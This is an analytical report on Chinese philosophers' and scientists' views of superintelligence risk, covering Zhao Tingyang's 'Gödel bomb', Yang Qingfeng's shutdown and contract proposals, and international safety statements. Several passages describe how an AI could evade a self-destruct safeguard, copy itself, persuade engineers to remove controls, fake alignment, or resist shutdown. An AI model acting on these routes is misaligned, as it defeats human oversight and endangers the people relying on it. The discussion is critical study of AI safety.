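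His warning about human desires and values is harder to dismiss. The human writing that language models learn from is full of ambition, jealousy, loyalty and revenge, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's preferences. The abstract of the 2019 article doesn't make clear whether by learning human values Zhao meant being able to reproduce and predict them or having desires of one's own. If he meant the first, ChatGPT had come a long way towards what he called most dangerous, and a reader would expect it to have raised his estimate of the danger. If he meant the second, a reader would expect no change, because a model can write a convincing jealous letter without having learned jealousy.

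### How the Gödel bomb was meant to work

Zhao's self-destruct device is the part of his position most likely to have changed. Suppose that an AI runs an electricity grid and that one of its rules forbids it to cut off hospitals. One day it concludes that the grid would be more efficient without this rule, and it starts to edit its own program. The bomb detects the attempt and destroys the AI before the change takes effect. (The grid is an invented example, but the trigger is Zhao's.)

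The bomb is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His proof relied on a statement that refers to itself, and the bomb similarly goes off when a program tries to act on itself.

The design is attractive because nobody has to work out what the AI wants or persuade it to want something else. It also doesn't depend on people noticing the danger in time, which Jiang had expected them to fail to do. And it follows from Zhao's own diagnosis that AI becomes dangerous when it starts to rewrite its rules. If so, that is the right moment to stop it.

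The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the program. Engineers write only a small part of a system like AlphaGo or ChatGPT. Most of its behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model. If the bomb protects these numbers, any learning after it is armed will set it off. If it protects only the code that engineers wrote, the AI's behaviour can change completely without setting it off. A more sophisticated bomb might distinguish permitted learning from forbidden rewriting, but its designers would have to specify in advance every kind of dangerous change.

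An AI might also write a separate, more powerful program without editing its own code. The new program would contain a bomb only if the AI chose to put one in. Copying causes the same problem, and Yang thinks a superintelligence facing shutdown might copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of shutting it down. An AI that persuasive could presumably also talk an engineer into removing the bomb.

Zhao's own book may contain the best objection. According to Zhou's review, Zhao proposes self-destruct mechanisms in the second chapter and in the third describes an AI whose universal language lets it redefine every program system. Such an AI could change what its rules mean without changing their text. In the grid example, it might keep the rule about hospitals but classify most hospitals as something else. A bomb triggered by edits would not go off. Zhao could answer that the bomb is supposed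 to go off earlier, when the AI first tries to acquire this power. But inventing a language doesn't obviously involve changing a program, so the bomb might not go off then either.

Finally, Zhao's device depends on his politics because somebody has to install the bomb. A government or company that expected an advantage from an AI that could improve itself would have a reason to leave the bomb out, and a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

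### When did he give it up?

Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, writes that the Gödel bomb was a thought experiment and that its proposer has abandoned it. In the abstract, he does not name the proposer, though the idea is Zhao's, or give a date or reason. Searches found no withdrawal in Zhao's own words, so Yang is the only source for this claim. He is a fairly good source because he specialises in the subject and Zhao publicly recommended his next book. In his November 2025 essay on the continuity thesis, Yang also says that the bomb would fail, but this is his own judgement and doesn't explain why Zhao abandoned it.

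ChatGPT can't have caused Zhao to withdraw the idea if he did so before its release. He was still proposing self-destruct mechanisms in the 2022 book, and he must have dropped them by 20 September 2025, when Yang's article appeared. If the book reflects what he thought when it came out, he changed his mind during the next three years, almost all of which came after ChatGPT.

The book may not reliably show what Zhao believed when it was published. Its third chapter, as Zhou describes it, closely resembles the 2019 article, and the self-destruct proposal dates from 2018. Zhao may have reused older material despite already doubting some of it. He would probably have cut an idea he had firmly rejected or added a warning, so a withdrawal after ChatGPT is still more likely than one before, but this evidence is much weaker than a dated retraction.

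Even a withdrawal in 2023 or later wouldn't show that ChatGPT was the reason, because most of the objections to the bomb don't depend on language models. AlphaGo had already shown that a system's behaviour could come from numbers learned in training, and the argument about a universal language was in Zhao's own book. ChatGPT may have made these problems more vivid, or a colleague may have pointed one out.

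It is also unclear how much Zhao gave up by dropping the self-destruct device. Ding presented it in 2018 as a technical design and one of the baseline conditions for safety. If Zhao meant it that way, dropping it removed a basic safety condition from his plan. But Yang says Zhao only ever meant it as a thought experiment, in which case he may have given up little more than an illustration.

### The 2026 endorsement and the five questions

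In June 2026 Zhao recommended Yang's book *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses* in comments published in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He said that humanity's most significant new perplexity is whether superintelligence is imminent, and noted that scientists' expectations differ. He praised the book but added that all the strategies for responding have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective". He said that people still needed better solutions and that he hoped there would be enough time to find them.

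Zhao's recommendation is short and meant to promote the book, so it is a poor guide to his full position. But he wrote in it that every remedy may fail, including the author's. People rarely say that when recommending a book, so he probably meant it.

| Question | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible? | Yes, if AI becomes self-conscious | Still serious enough to need better solutions | Repeated view, by implication |
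| When? | A long-term risk | Scientists disagree about whether it is imminent | Possible revision |
| How would it do harm? | By rewriting its rules to suit its own interests | No statement found | No result |
| What should people do? | Provide abundant energy, build in self-destruction, establish tianxia | Yang reports that he dropped the bomb; every response may fail | Probable revision on the bomb; no result on energy or tianxia |
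| How urgent? | Safety conditions needed for a long-term risk | Hopes there will be enough time | Possible revision |

Zhao's statements on timing are hard to compare because he gives no date in either period. In 2018 he put superintelligence among the long-term risks. In 2026 he wrote as if it might be close, but he was describing a disagreement among scientists and didn't say which side he was on, so his own forecast may not have become shorter. Yang also quotes a passage, apparently Zhao's, saying that AI began as a problem about knowledge and would become a problem about humanity's ultimate fate "in the not distant future". The online reprint of Yang's essay omits the notes that would date the passage. If Zhao wrote it before ChatGPT, he already thought the danger was fairly near, and there is little sign that his view of the timing changed.

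It is similarly unclear whether Zhao's sense of urgency grew. His hope that time will wait suggests he worries it might not, and nothing in Ding's summary of the 2018 essay has quite that tone. But in 2018 Zhao was already trying to establish conditions for human survival, while most of the scientists in the Chinese debate were discussing useful tools, so he may have felt the same urgency then and expressed it differently.

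His doubt about every remedy isn't a clear reversal either. In 2018 Zhao named conditions he thought safety required, but he could have believed even then that meeting them all might not be enough. The 2026 comment and Yang's report about the bomb together make a revision likely, because Zhao once had a specific technical safeguard to offer, and in 2026 he asked for better solutions without suggesting any. He didn't mention tianxia in the comment, but he was writing only a few lines to recommend someone else's book and had little reason to.

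## Which other philosophers began to treat superintelligence as a real problem?

Unlike Zhao Tingyang, most of the philosophers who took up superintelligence after November 2022 had been working on other subjects, such as Marxism or the study of memory, so their writings on it are mostly first statements of their views.

Two professors of philosophy at Fudan University responded early, in a journal roundtable of May 2023. Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), asked whether AI might dethrone humans and take their place. He thought natural language and the human brain had made human civilisation possible but also limited it. Space travel and atomic physics had changed people's surroundings but left the thinking to people, whereas a language model takes over language itself, without the brain's limits on memory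 and stamina. Wang expected conversation between people to give way to conversation with machines, and perhaps one day to conversation among machines.

Wang also had ordinary worries, such as lost jobs and students who stop learning because ChatGPT answers for them. But he borrowed Martin Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has a definite object, and dread, which doesn't, and said that ChatGPT inspired both. The dread came from not knowing how the system worked or whether people could control it. He connected these two uncertainties through Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must obey humans. If OpenAI's own experts couldn't explain where the model's abilities came from, he argued, they couldn't guarantee that it would always obey.

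Wang's argument is incomplete without a reason to doubt that testing can stand in for understanding. Doctors relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had watched its effects in a great many patients. Such testing is enough if the thing tested behaves the same way outside the test. Jiang Xiaoyuan's worry about machines that fail tests on purpose gives a reason for doubt, since a very capable AI might not meet that condition.

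Wang disagreed with Zhao about consciousness, though without naming him. He thought it pointless to argue about whether a machine is conscious or a subject once it can do what people do and also what they can't. On this view, evidence of greater capability is directly relevant to the danger, whereas on Zhao's 2019 account it need not be.

In 2023 Wang described two remedies, which he called extremes, without choosing one. The first came from the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote that a burning fuse must be cut before the spark reaches the explosive. The second came from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who wants the people who have to live with a technology to have a say in designing it. Wang said the choice depended on how one judged the situation, and that nobody knew whether GPT was close to the critical point.

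By March 2025, Wang Xingfu had decided that people would certainly lose a contest of intelligence with AI, and that it might destroy or enslave them. He wrote *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the age of AI") (Wang 2025) just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world with a cheap and capable open model. He praised the model warmly, and even thought that by displaying its reasoning it had removed some of the mystery that bothered him in 2023. (The displayed reasoning is more text that the model has learned to produce, so it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.) But he also brought up the fuse again, this time without mentioning Feenberg, and wanted people to set limits on AI and improve its applications instead of chasing AGI or superintelligence.

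Wang's 2023 article states his earliest known position. He later moved from an open question to a recommendation, but both texts came after ChatGPT, so its release doesn't explain the difference between them. His 2025 article points to other influences, mainly DeepSeek, the spread of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and interviews with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### A new being, or a new tool?

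The other Fudan professor at the roundtable, Wang Jinlin (2023), in *“诸神之战”* ("War of the gods"), thought ChatGPT was a new tool but also a sign that a new kind of being was coming. He reasoned that knowledge and language make people what they are, so human nature changes when a machine produces both. He pointed out that people were already adopting phrases ChatGPT had generated, and worried that these would contaminate the language people share, as edited genes might contaminate the gene pool.

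He wrote that people once projected their own powers onto God and took them back in modern times. They could do this, he argued, because God existed only as an idea. People are now projecting thought and decision-making onto AI, which exists and acts in the world, so they may not be able to take these powers back this time.

Wang Jinlin concluded that neither the pause letter nor the gradual transition favoured by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could stop the new being from arriving, because both still treated AI as a tool. This doesn't follow, since a halt in training would delay a new being as effectively as a new tool if laboratories complied. He may have meant that a delay is useless if people spend it misunderstanding what they are building. That is more plausible, but the pause would still give them time to understand it better.

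Wang Jinlin's claim could also be true if AI never becomes superintelligent. Machines could reshape language and knowledge while remaining less capable than people in many ways, and he granted that existing models had no will of their own. He came closest to predicting superintelligence when he suggested that morality, creativity and other human strengths might lose their importance and disappear, as hand spinning did after spinning machines arrived. The idea wasn't new to Chinese philosophy, since Wang Tian'en had argued in 2022 that AI changes how humans exist, but as far as is known Wang Jinlin had not stated it before.

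### Impossible AGI and inevitable superintelligence

Wang and Ma, the Xiamen University philosophers, submitted their paper in July 2023. In the abstract, they call the known obstacles to AI solvable in principle but still rule out AGI "represented by ChatGPT". This is puzzling, though the rest of the paper partly explains it. They class ChatGPT as weak AI, which already exists, and treat AGI as a goal that nobody has reached, so they are not claiming that ChatGPT's successors will stop improving.

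The solvable obstacles are familiar objections from the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers say that a computer can't feel anything, and others say that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is more than a machine. John Searle argued that a person in a closed room could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language, and that a computer is in the same position. Wang and Ma reply mainly with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. Likewise, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes the usual reactions, so a computer could have it. They add that a robot should count as understanding language if it can connect spoken instructions to the objects around it and to its own plans.

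Wang and Ma's own objection to AGI is what they call the human–machine distinction puzzle. AGI is supposed to match human intelligence, and they say that to establish this, we must be able to compare the two and therefore tell them apart. They imagine a virus that threatens to kill all humans but leaves dogs unharmed. Surgeons save people by transplanting their brains into dogs, and soon the streets are full of dogs with human brains. Everything we thought we knew about the difference between people and dogs now fails, so that difference was never a necessary one. Wang and Ma think the same is true of human intelligence and AGI. They conclude that because nobody can draw a line between the two, the question of whether AGI is possible has no meaning, and AGI can't be achieved.

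They compare recognising a superintelligence to recognising baldness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but anyone can see that a man with no hair is bald. People could likewise recognise a superintelligence because it would be so far beyond them.

Wang and Ma's comparison with baldness works against their conclusion. Men do go bald, although no single hair makes the difference, and a machine could pass through the human range without any test marking the moment. If a question is meaningless, "no" is as bad an answer to it as "yes". At most, Wang and Ma have shown that nobody could say exactly when AGI had arrived, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

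Wang and Ma don't think it would, because they consider superintelligence inevitable. Their case is thin. Functionalism allows a machine to be conscious, but it gives no reason to expect one that is smarter than people. They take the inevitability from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045, and don't try to derive it from anything ChatGPT can do.

They then distinguish two possible futures. A "homo-intelligence society" has room for only one kind of advanced intelligence, and each new kind destroys and replaces the last. In a "hetero-intelligence society", several kinds live together and benefit from each other. These could include genetically enhanced humans, swarms of machines that are intelligent only as a group, and a superintelligent planet. Wang and Ma hope to move people from the first future to the second. They recommend laws, independent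 ethics committees like those in medicine, and a worldwide organisation. They also want people to stop insisting that AI must only obey, and to cultivate compassion in it as early as possible, which they think would probably prevent extinction or enslavement.

Game theory is supposed to show that such a society is possible, but they never say what a superintelligence would gain from cooperating, and they describe it as an opponent against which people would have no advantage at all. In an ordinary partnership, each side has something the other wants, and it is hard to see what people would offer in this one. A compassionate AI would cooperate without needing to gain anything, but the whole plan then depends on knowing how to make an AI compassionate and on checking that it isn't pretending.

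Wang Xiaoyang took the distinction puzzle from his 2015 paper, *人工智能能否超越人类智能* ("Can AI surpass human intelligence?"), so his denial of AGI repeats an earlier view that ChatGPT did not change. The 2023 paper doesn't include his answer to the 2015 paper's title question, so we can't tell whether his view of superintelligence changed. Ma, a doctoral student in 2023, was stating a view for the first time.

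### How Yang Qingfeng came to the subject

Yang Qingfeng has written more about superintelligence than any of these authors. He told Zhou Yiting (2025), in *Prof. YANG Qingfeng on Bridging Minds and Machines*, that he entered the philosophy of AI in 2017, around the time AI became a national strategy in China. His main subject was memory. Yang (2020), in *Psychologism in Memory Studies and Its Beyond*, criticised the habit of treating psychology as the starting point for studying memory, and he published a book on memory studies and AI the same year. He also worked on data ethics.

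This work drew his attention to what AI lacked. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for skills and for events in one's own life. Yang said in the 2025 interview that AI was good at the first but had difficulty with the other two, and that a large language model had trouble retaining all its conversations. He also thinks that human memory selects and rebuilds the past, whereas a computer stores it. Someone with these interests might easily have dismissed superintelligence as a distraction.

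Instead, Yang led the writing of *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), which he presented at Fudan on 26 April 2025. The title refers to the small number of people who think artificial superintelligence (ASI) is feasible. Yang and his co-authors tried to persuade everyone else that ASI is a pressing problem and not just science fiction. They identified three routes to it: AGI, embodied AI (which acts through a body such as a robot's), and "interactive intelligence".

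They also explained why opinion had begun to shift, citing a late 2024 warning by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that AI able to reason would be unpredictable, Altman's talk of superintelligence speeding up science, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2025 proposals on catastrophic risk. They did not list ChatGPT, which had come out almost two and a half years before the report. Yang therefore attributed the timing of the shift more to what prominent scientists were saying than to ChatGPT.

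Liu Yongmou, a Renmin University philosopher who co-published the report, disagreed with it. He told the same forum that superintelligence research was a "dangerous fantasy" and AGI a marketing ploy, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025). At the other extreme, Pan Tianqun of Nanjing University described an "Ω-agent", a superintelligence that might one day leave Earth and merge with the cosmos. Yang took a middle position, calling superintelligence a "tangible reality" that people needed to prepare for.

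Yang's first known statement about superintelligence came after ChatGPT. It is documented that he moved from studying memory to studying superintelligence, but nothing shows that he had previously thought the danger small.

### Three breaks and a leap

Yang's most theoretical work on the subject is his essay on the continuity thesis, in the November 2025 issue of *Social Sciences in China*. Its English abstract describes something like "a rock marked by fissures", cracked but not yet broken apart, rather than a steady climb to superintelligence.

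The first crack is technological and appears when AI turns from a tool into an agent. Yang uses the example of RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot. Given a task, it can reason about which nearby object would work as an improvised hammer. Yang sees a degree of agency in this. The degree is small because a person still decides that something needs hammering.

The second crack is philosophical. Existing models learn from human records, but a future AI might learn directly from the physical world, or from animals, and so become a knower in its own right, with knowledge that no human body could have experienced. Yang calls the last crack ontological, meaning that it concerns what exists and how. He uses Zhao's phrase "upgrade of existence" for the effect of AI in general and says that superintelligence would bring a more abrupt "leap of existence".

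If Yang is right about these breaks, we can infer little about superintelligence from a good safety record with today's AI. But the breaks would also make superintelligence harder to predict. Yang's evidence that it is coming is progress along existing routes, which counts as evidence only if those routes continue far enough. He could answer that steady progress can lead to a sudden break, as water heats gradually and then boils. That seems right, but steady progress alone wouldn't show at what point the break will come, just as someone who had never seen water boil couldn't work out its boiling point from watching it warm.

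Yang has not consistently rejected the continuity theory, which treats superintelligence as a future stage of AI. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) responded to scholars who dismiss superintelligence as a new catchphrase or a form of entertainment. He agreed that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but thought that dwelling on them would miss its deeper meaning, which he explained partly through the continuity theory.

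The word "leap" comes from Søren Kierkegaard, who wrote about Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son because God had commanded it. Yang writes that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally, but may be able to meet superintelligence only with unconditional trust, like Abraham's. Abraham believed that God was good, but Yang gives no comparable reason to believe this of a superintelligence, and elsewhere in the essay he describes it as a possible threat to civilisation.

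He is also inconsistent about how real the prospect is. In April 2025 he called it a tangible reality. In the November essay he again treated superintelligence as real, but said that its mechanism and the route to it were unclear, and that he wasn't trying to prove AGI or superintelligence possible. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's summary of his 2026 book, *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, the three routes have established "a solid scientific foundation" for superintelligence.

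These differences probably reflect the kind of text more than growing confidence, since the April 2025 report was already confident. The report and the book are meant to persuade readers to care, whereas the November essay is philosophical speculation in a leading academic journal. "Solid foundation" comes from a summary that promotes the book, and it could mean only that serious researchers are working on each route. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether any of the routes leads to superintelligence.

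### Danger without malice

Yang thinks that the greatest threat from superintelligence is its "autonomous logic" rather than ill will. According to the book's summary, even an AI aligned with human values might pursue human goals without limit and so cause a "civilizational reset". In the November essay, he compares such a reset to restarting a computer, routine maintenance that clears faults and lets updates take effect. A superintelligence could see restarting a civilisation the same way.

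As an invented example, suppose people ask a superintelligence to end corruption. It finds that corruption returns wherever people have official posts, money and relatives, so it abolishes all institutions and replaces them with ones it runs itself. It has done what people asked, without hating anybody.

Yang's point holds if alignment means only that the AI faithfully pursues the goals it has been given, which would be easier for people to specify than everything they care about. If alignment means sharing everything people care about, a critic could fairly object that such an AI was never aligned, because people value their institutions and their say in running them.

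Yang's diagnosis differs from the one in Zhao's 2019 article, where hostility comes from desires and values. On Zhao's account, an AI without human desires would be less dangerous, but on Yang's it could be just as dangerous, since it only needs a goal and the ability to pursue it too far. Wang Xingfu's 2025 article takes up the same idea through Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

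In his September 2025 article on catastrophic risk, Yang reviewed four technical remedies and found fault with most of them. He reports that many people consider Bengio's "scientist AI" too idealistic. Superalignment, the attempt to align a superintelligence with human values, requires the weak to control the strong. A third proposal, which he calls controversial, is to train a model on text written by other models until its performance collapses. The fourth is to weaken a superintelligence through distillation, which normally means training one model on another's output. The last two are rather odd safeguards, because they only work while people still control the training, and at that point they could simply stop it.

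### A machine that agrees to be switched off

Yang explores the problem through a thought experiment about shutdown. People don't owe a hammer an explanation when they discard it, but once AI becomes an agent, it may respond to the news that someone is about to turn it off. Yang suggests that it might copy itself or talk people out of the shutdown, but it might also freeze in fear and wait.

He thinks it would be better than the Gödel bomb for the AI to shut itself down, which it would do because its highest principle is to treat humans as ends. He likens this to human self-sacrifice. He distinguishes his principle from "human-centred" AI, which in his view still treats AI as an instrument. Xiao Yanghua, a Fudan computer scientist who endorsed the book, evidently missed this distinction, because he praised the book for agreeing that technology must remain human-centred.

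Yang describes only how an AI would behave if it already had the right principle. A superintelligence whose overriding aim is to prove theorems would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't prove any afterwards. Telling it that humans are ends would tell it what Yang values but give it no reason to share that value. It might even profess the principle while people could still switch it off, then abandon it once they couldn't. Yang needs a method for instilling the principle and another for checking that the AI has adopted it, so he still faces superalignment's problem of how the weak can control the strong.

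A superintelligence that sincerely held the principle might not shut down either. If it were running hospitals, it might decide that patients would die without it and that an agent who treats people as ends can't abandon them. Or it might think that respecting people includes telling them honestly why they are making a mistake. Yang rules out persuasion, but the idea of treating people as ends comes from Immanuel Kant's ethics, in which giving people true reasons and letting them decide is a way of respecting them. Yang wants something closer to obedience on this one question. That would need a more specific rule, which would also have to define whose order counts when one government commands the shutdown and another forbids it.

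The proposal does have some value as a description of the goal. It bases safety on what the AI wants, so it would still work when people could no longer control the machine, unlike safeguards that depend on human control.

### A contract with a superintelligence

Yang also proposes an agreement between people and AI that benefits both. He told Zhou Yiting that he drew on Faust's bargain with the devil, Thomas Hobbes's idea of a covenant and John Rawls's theory of justice. The 2025 report gave only a rough outline of the agreement. A second report followed at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) describes the contract in the second report as one that all parties can always renegotiate on an equal footing.

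Yang's team developed the idea further in their June 2026 report on risk in the age of superintelligence. They borrow the term "spherical risk" from the work of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk and use it for danger that arises from the whole relationship in which people and AI live together. They say regulators can't list this danger item by item, as they would a product's faults. The contract is supposed to manage the relationship through software that monitors it for "ethical frictions", suspends any action on which the rules conflict, and passes the question to people.

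They use a four-valued logic for this, which usually means adding "both true and false" and "neither" to the usual "true" and "false". Suppose a patient tells a care robot to keep a symptom secret, but the hospital requires it to report all symptoms. Reporting is then both permitted and forbidden. A program with only two values might choose arbitrarily or break down, but this one would record a conflict and call a nurse. The team calls an AI built around such a contract an "Ethicist AI".

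This could be quite useful for the robot, since the hospital can inspect its software and replace it if it misbehaves. But a superintelligence that doesn't care about the contract has no reason to report a friction or wait for the nurse, and it may be able to change the monitoring software. People would need a way to enforce the contract against something more capable than themselves.

Yang's philosophical sources make the problem worse. Hobbes thought that agreements were mere words without a power strong enough to enforce them, and here only the superintelligence could be that power. Rawls assumed that the parties to a scheme of justice are similar enough in ability that none can dominate the others, and superintelligence by definition violates this. Faust's pact with a far more powerful being is the best precedent, though not an encouraging one.

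Yang and his colleagues partly see this. They observe that states have formed alliances out of need, and that a state which grows powerful enough may leave. They call this a negative contract and propose a positive one, in which both sides gain from staying. But a positive contract can also fail if one side comes to gain more by leaving. People have a lot to offer an AI that depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Once it can provide these for itself, people have to benefit it in some other way, and the report's introduction doesn't identify one. In the November essay, Yang says that people and machines don't inherently harm each other and that each develops better through contact with the other. This may be true of present-day AI, but he would have to prove that it is also true of a superintelligence.

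The contract's terms are also in tension. The April report provides for renegotiation on an equal footing, while the June report reserves the final decision for humans. An AI that accepted the June terms would accept a subordinate position. That arrangement might be sensible, but the word "contract" makes it sound more mutual than it is.

### Zhang Xiaoyu's civilization contract

Zhang Xiaoyu has proposed a "civilization contract" between humans and AI. His case is unusual because conversations with a chatbot helped shape the idea.

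It is harder to say what the conversations add to the case for such a contract. Human writing is full of promises, treaties and stories about keeping faith, so a chatbot would probably call a contract between humans and AI reasonable whether or not a superintelligence would keep it. The conversations could still have helped Zhang find objections or sharpen his reasoning. There is no earlier text by Zhang on superintelligence for comparison, so the proposal counts as his first statement on the subject.

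## Which international warnings did Chinese scientists sign, and what did they endorse?

Most of the philosophers who took up superintelligence after ChatGPT did so in their own books and essays. Scientists based in China also signed at least eight public warnings with foreign colleagues between March 2023 and April 2026. The signatories asked for quite different things in each warning, and no scholar from China is confirmed to have signed all eight.

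### A six-month halt

The first was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, dates the letter 22 March, but *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a survey report, says it was launched on 29 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue.

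The letter also contains questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. Any one of these could be a reason to sign. Two days after the later launch date, Future of Life Institute staff answered objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) and warned that their answers didn't necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

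The institute counts 31,810 signatures, and the Chinese names that follow come from newspapers. The best-documented is Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He explained to *Wenhui Bao* in May 2023 why he had signed, and said that a six-month pause was necessary but wouldn't be enough. He also called existing AI an information-processing tool that only seems intelligent, whereas the letter describes laboratories racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds". Zeng evidently signed because he supported the pause, without agreeing with every description in the letter.

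The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes more signatories. One is named Cai, very probably Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University. Another is Zhang Yizhe, of Nanjing University of Science and Technology according to Communications Today's reprint of the story. Zhang said he didn't agree with everything in the letter, and hoped for better coordination between companies. The entrepreneurs Zhao Yaxiong and Chen Yongli also signed, as did Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, who talked mainly about homework and assessment rather than superintelligence.

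### A priority, and a miscount

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories want work to keep AI from wiping out humanity to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement forbids nothing and assigns no tasks, so a signatory accepts that the risk is real enough to deserve serious effort but could still favour or oppose almost any particular law.

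The word "alongside" also puts AI on the same list as nuclear war without claiming, as many readers assumed, that the two are equally dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) blurred this distinction in its headline, which describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" and was not part of the statement people signed.

TechNode counted three Chinese experts among the first signatories: Zeng Yi, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhan Xianyuan. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, where Zhan is an assistant professor. TechNode's count was about right for academics at the time. The Center for AI Safety's list of 31 May also included Brian Tse, who isn't a scientist but heads Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

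The list has since grown and now includes Cai Hengjin, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime. None of the three was in their present place on the 31 May list, so they probably signed later. That makes at least five mainland academics, and at least seven people counting Tse and Qin. Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed as China president of the electronics company HTC, would be an eighth. The center says it verified signatories by email or personal contact, so these names are more reliable than those on an open web petition.

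### Red lines

In October 2023 the computer scientists Ya-Qin Zhang, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell brought more than 20 experts to Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Zhang and Yao, a dean and Turing Award winner, both worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the meeting is better evidence of Chinese interest than a signature on a text drafted in America. According to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, only some of the participants signed the joint statement, so attending didn't necessarily mean endorsing it.

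CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). It is much more specific than the extinction statement. The signatories called on governments to monitor large data centres and to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They wanted independent auditors to examine the most advanced models. They also wanted governments to define red lines, and operators to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. Developers would have to satisfy regulators beforehand that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. Leading developers would also be expected to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

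The text appeared in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will", instead of "may". This is only slightly stronger, since something that will pose a risk still might not do any harm, but it shows that nobody softened the warning for Chinese readers. The signatories included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

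The participants in the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, tried to specify the red lines that the Ditchley statement had left undefined. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power, or deceive their creators, and of systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhao Tingyang wanted a device inside the machine, his Gödel bomb, to react to much the same kind of self-improvement, whereas the scientists wanted people to prevent it.

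Thirteen people based in China signed the statement in Beijing, more than three times as many as at Ditchley. They included Huang Tiejun, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who directs an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. These two had more at stake than the professors, because the red lines would limit what their companies could build. Signing created no legal duty for either company.

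The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was mainly about how to tell whether developers were keeping to the lines. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the signatories wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems wouldn't cross lines such as those from Beijing. They said countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. They also asked for research on ways for outsiders to verify the safety claims of a company or a state. Eleven of the signatories on IDAIS's list worked in China, including Yao, Zeng, Fu, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang. Ya-Qin Zhang took part but isn't on that list, which may be a mistake, since the organisers have marked him as a signatory elsewhere.

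At the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had put such risks largely in the future. Under the Beijing red lines, developers should never build a system that can deceive its creators. If some systems already could, someone had crossed that line or come very close to it. The Shanghai signatories asked for verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, which are easier to police than limits on what it is able to do. They also asked for an international body to coordinate the checking and for research on systems that are safe by design.

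Fifteen people based in China signed in Shanghai, including two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen aren't on the list, although Zhou attended and his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the meeting. Two of the laboratory's researchers did sign. Zhou may have disagreed with the text, thought signing was awkward for the head of a state-backed laboratory, or left early.

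### A ban with conditions, and a return to misuse

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, makes the most drastic demand of the eight. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description doesn't require self-consciousness, so the ban would cover machines that Zhao's definition leaves out.

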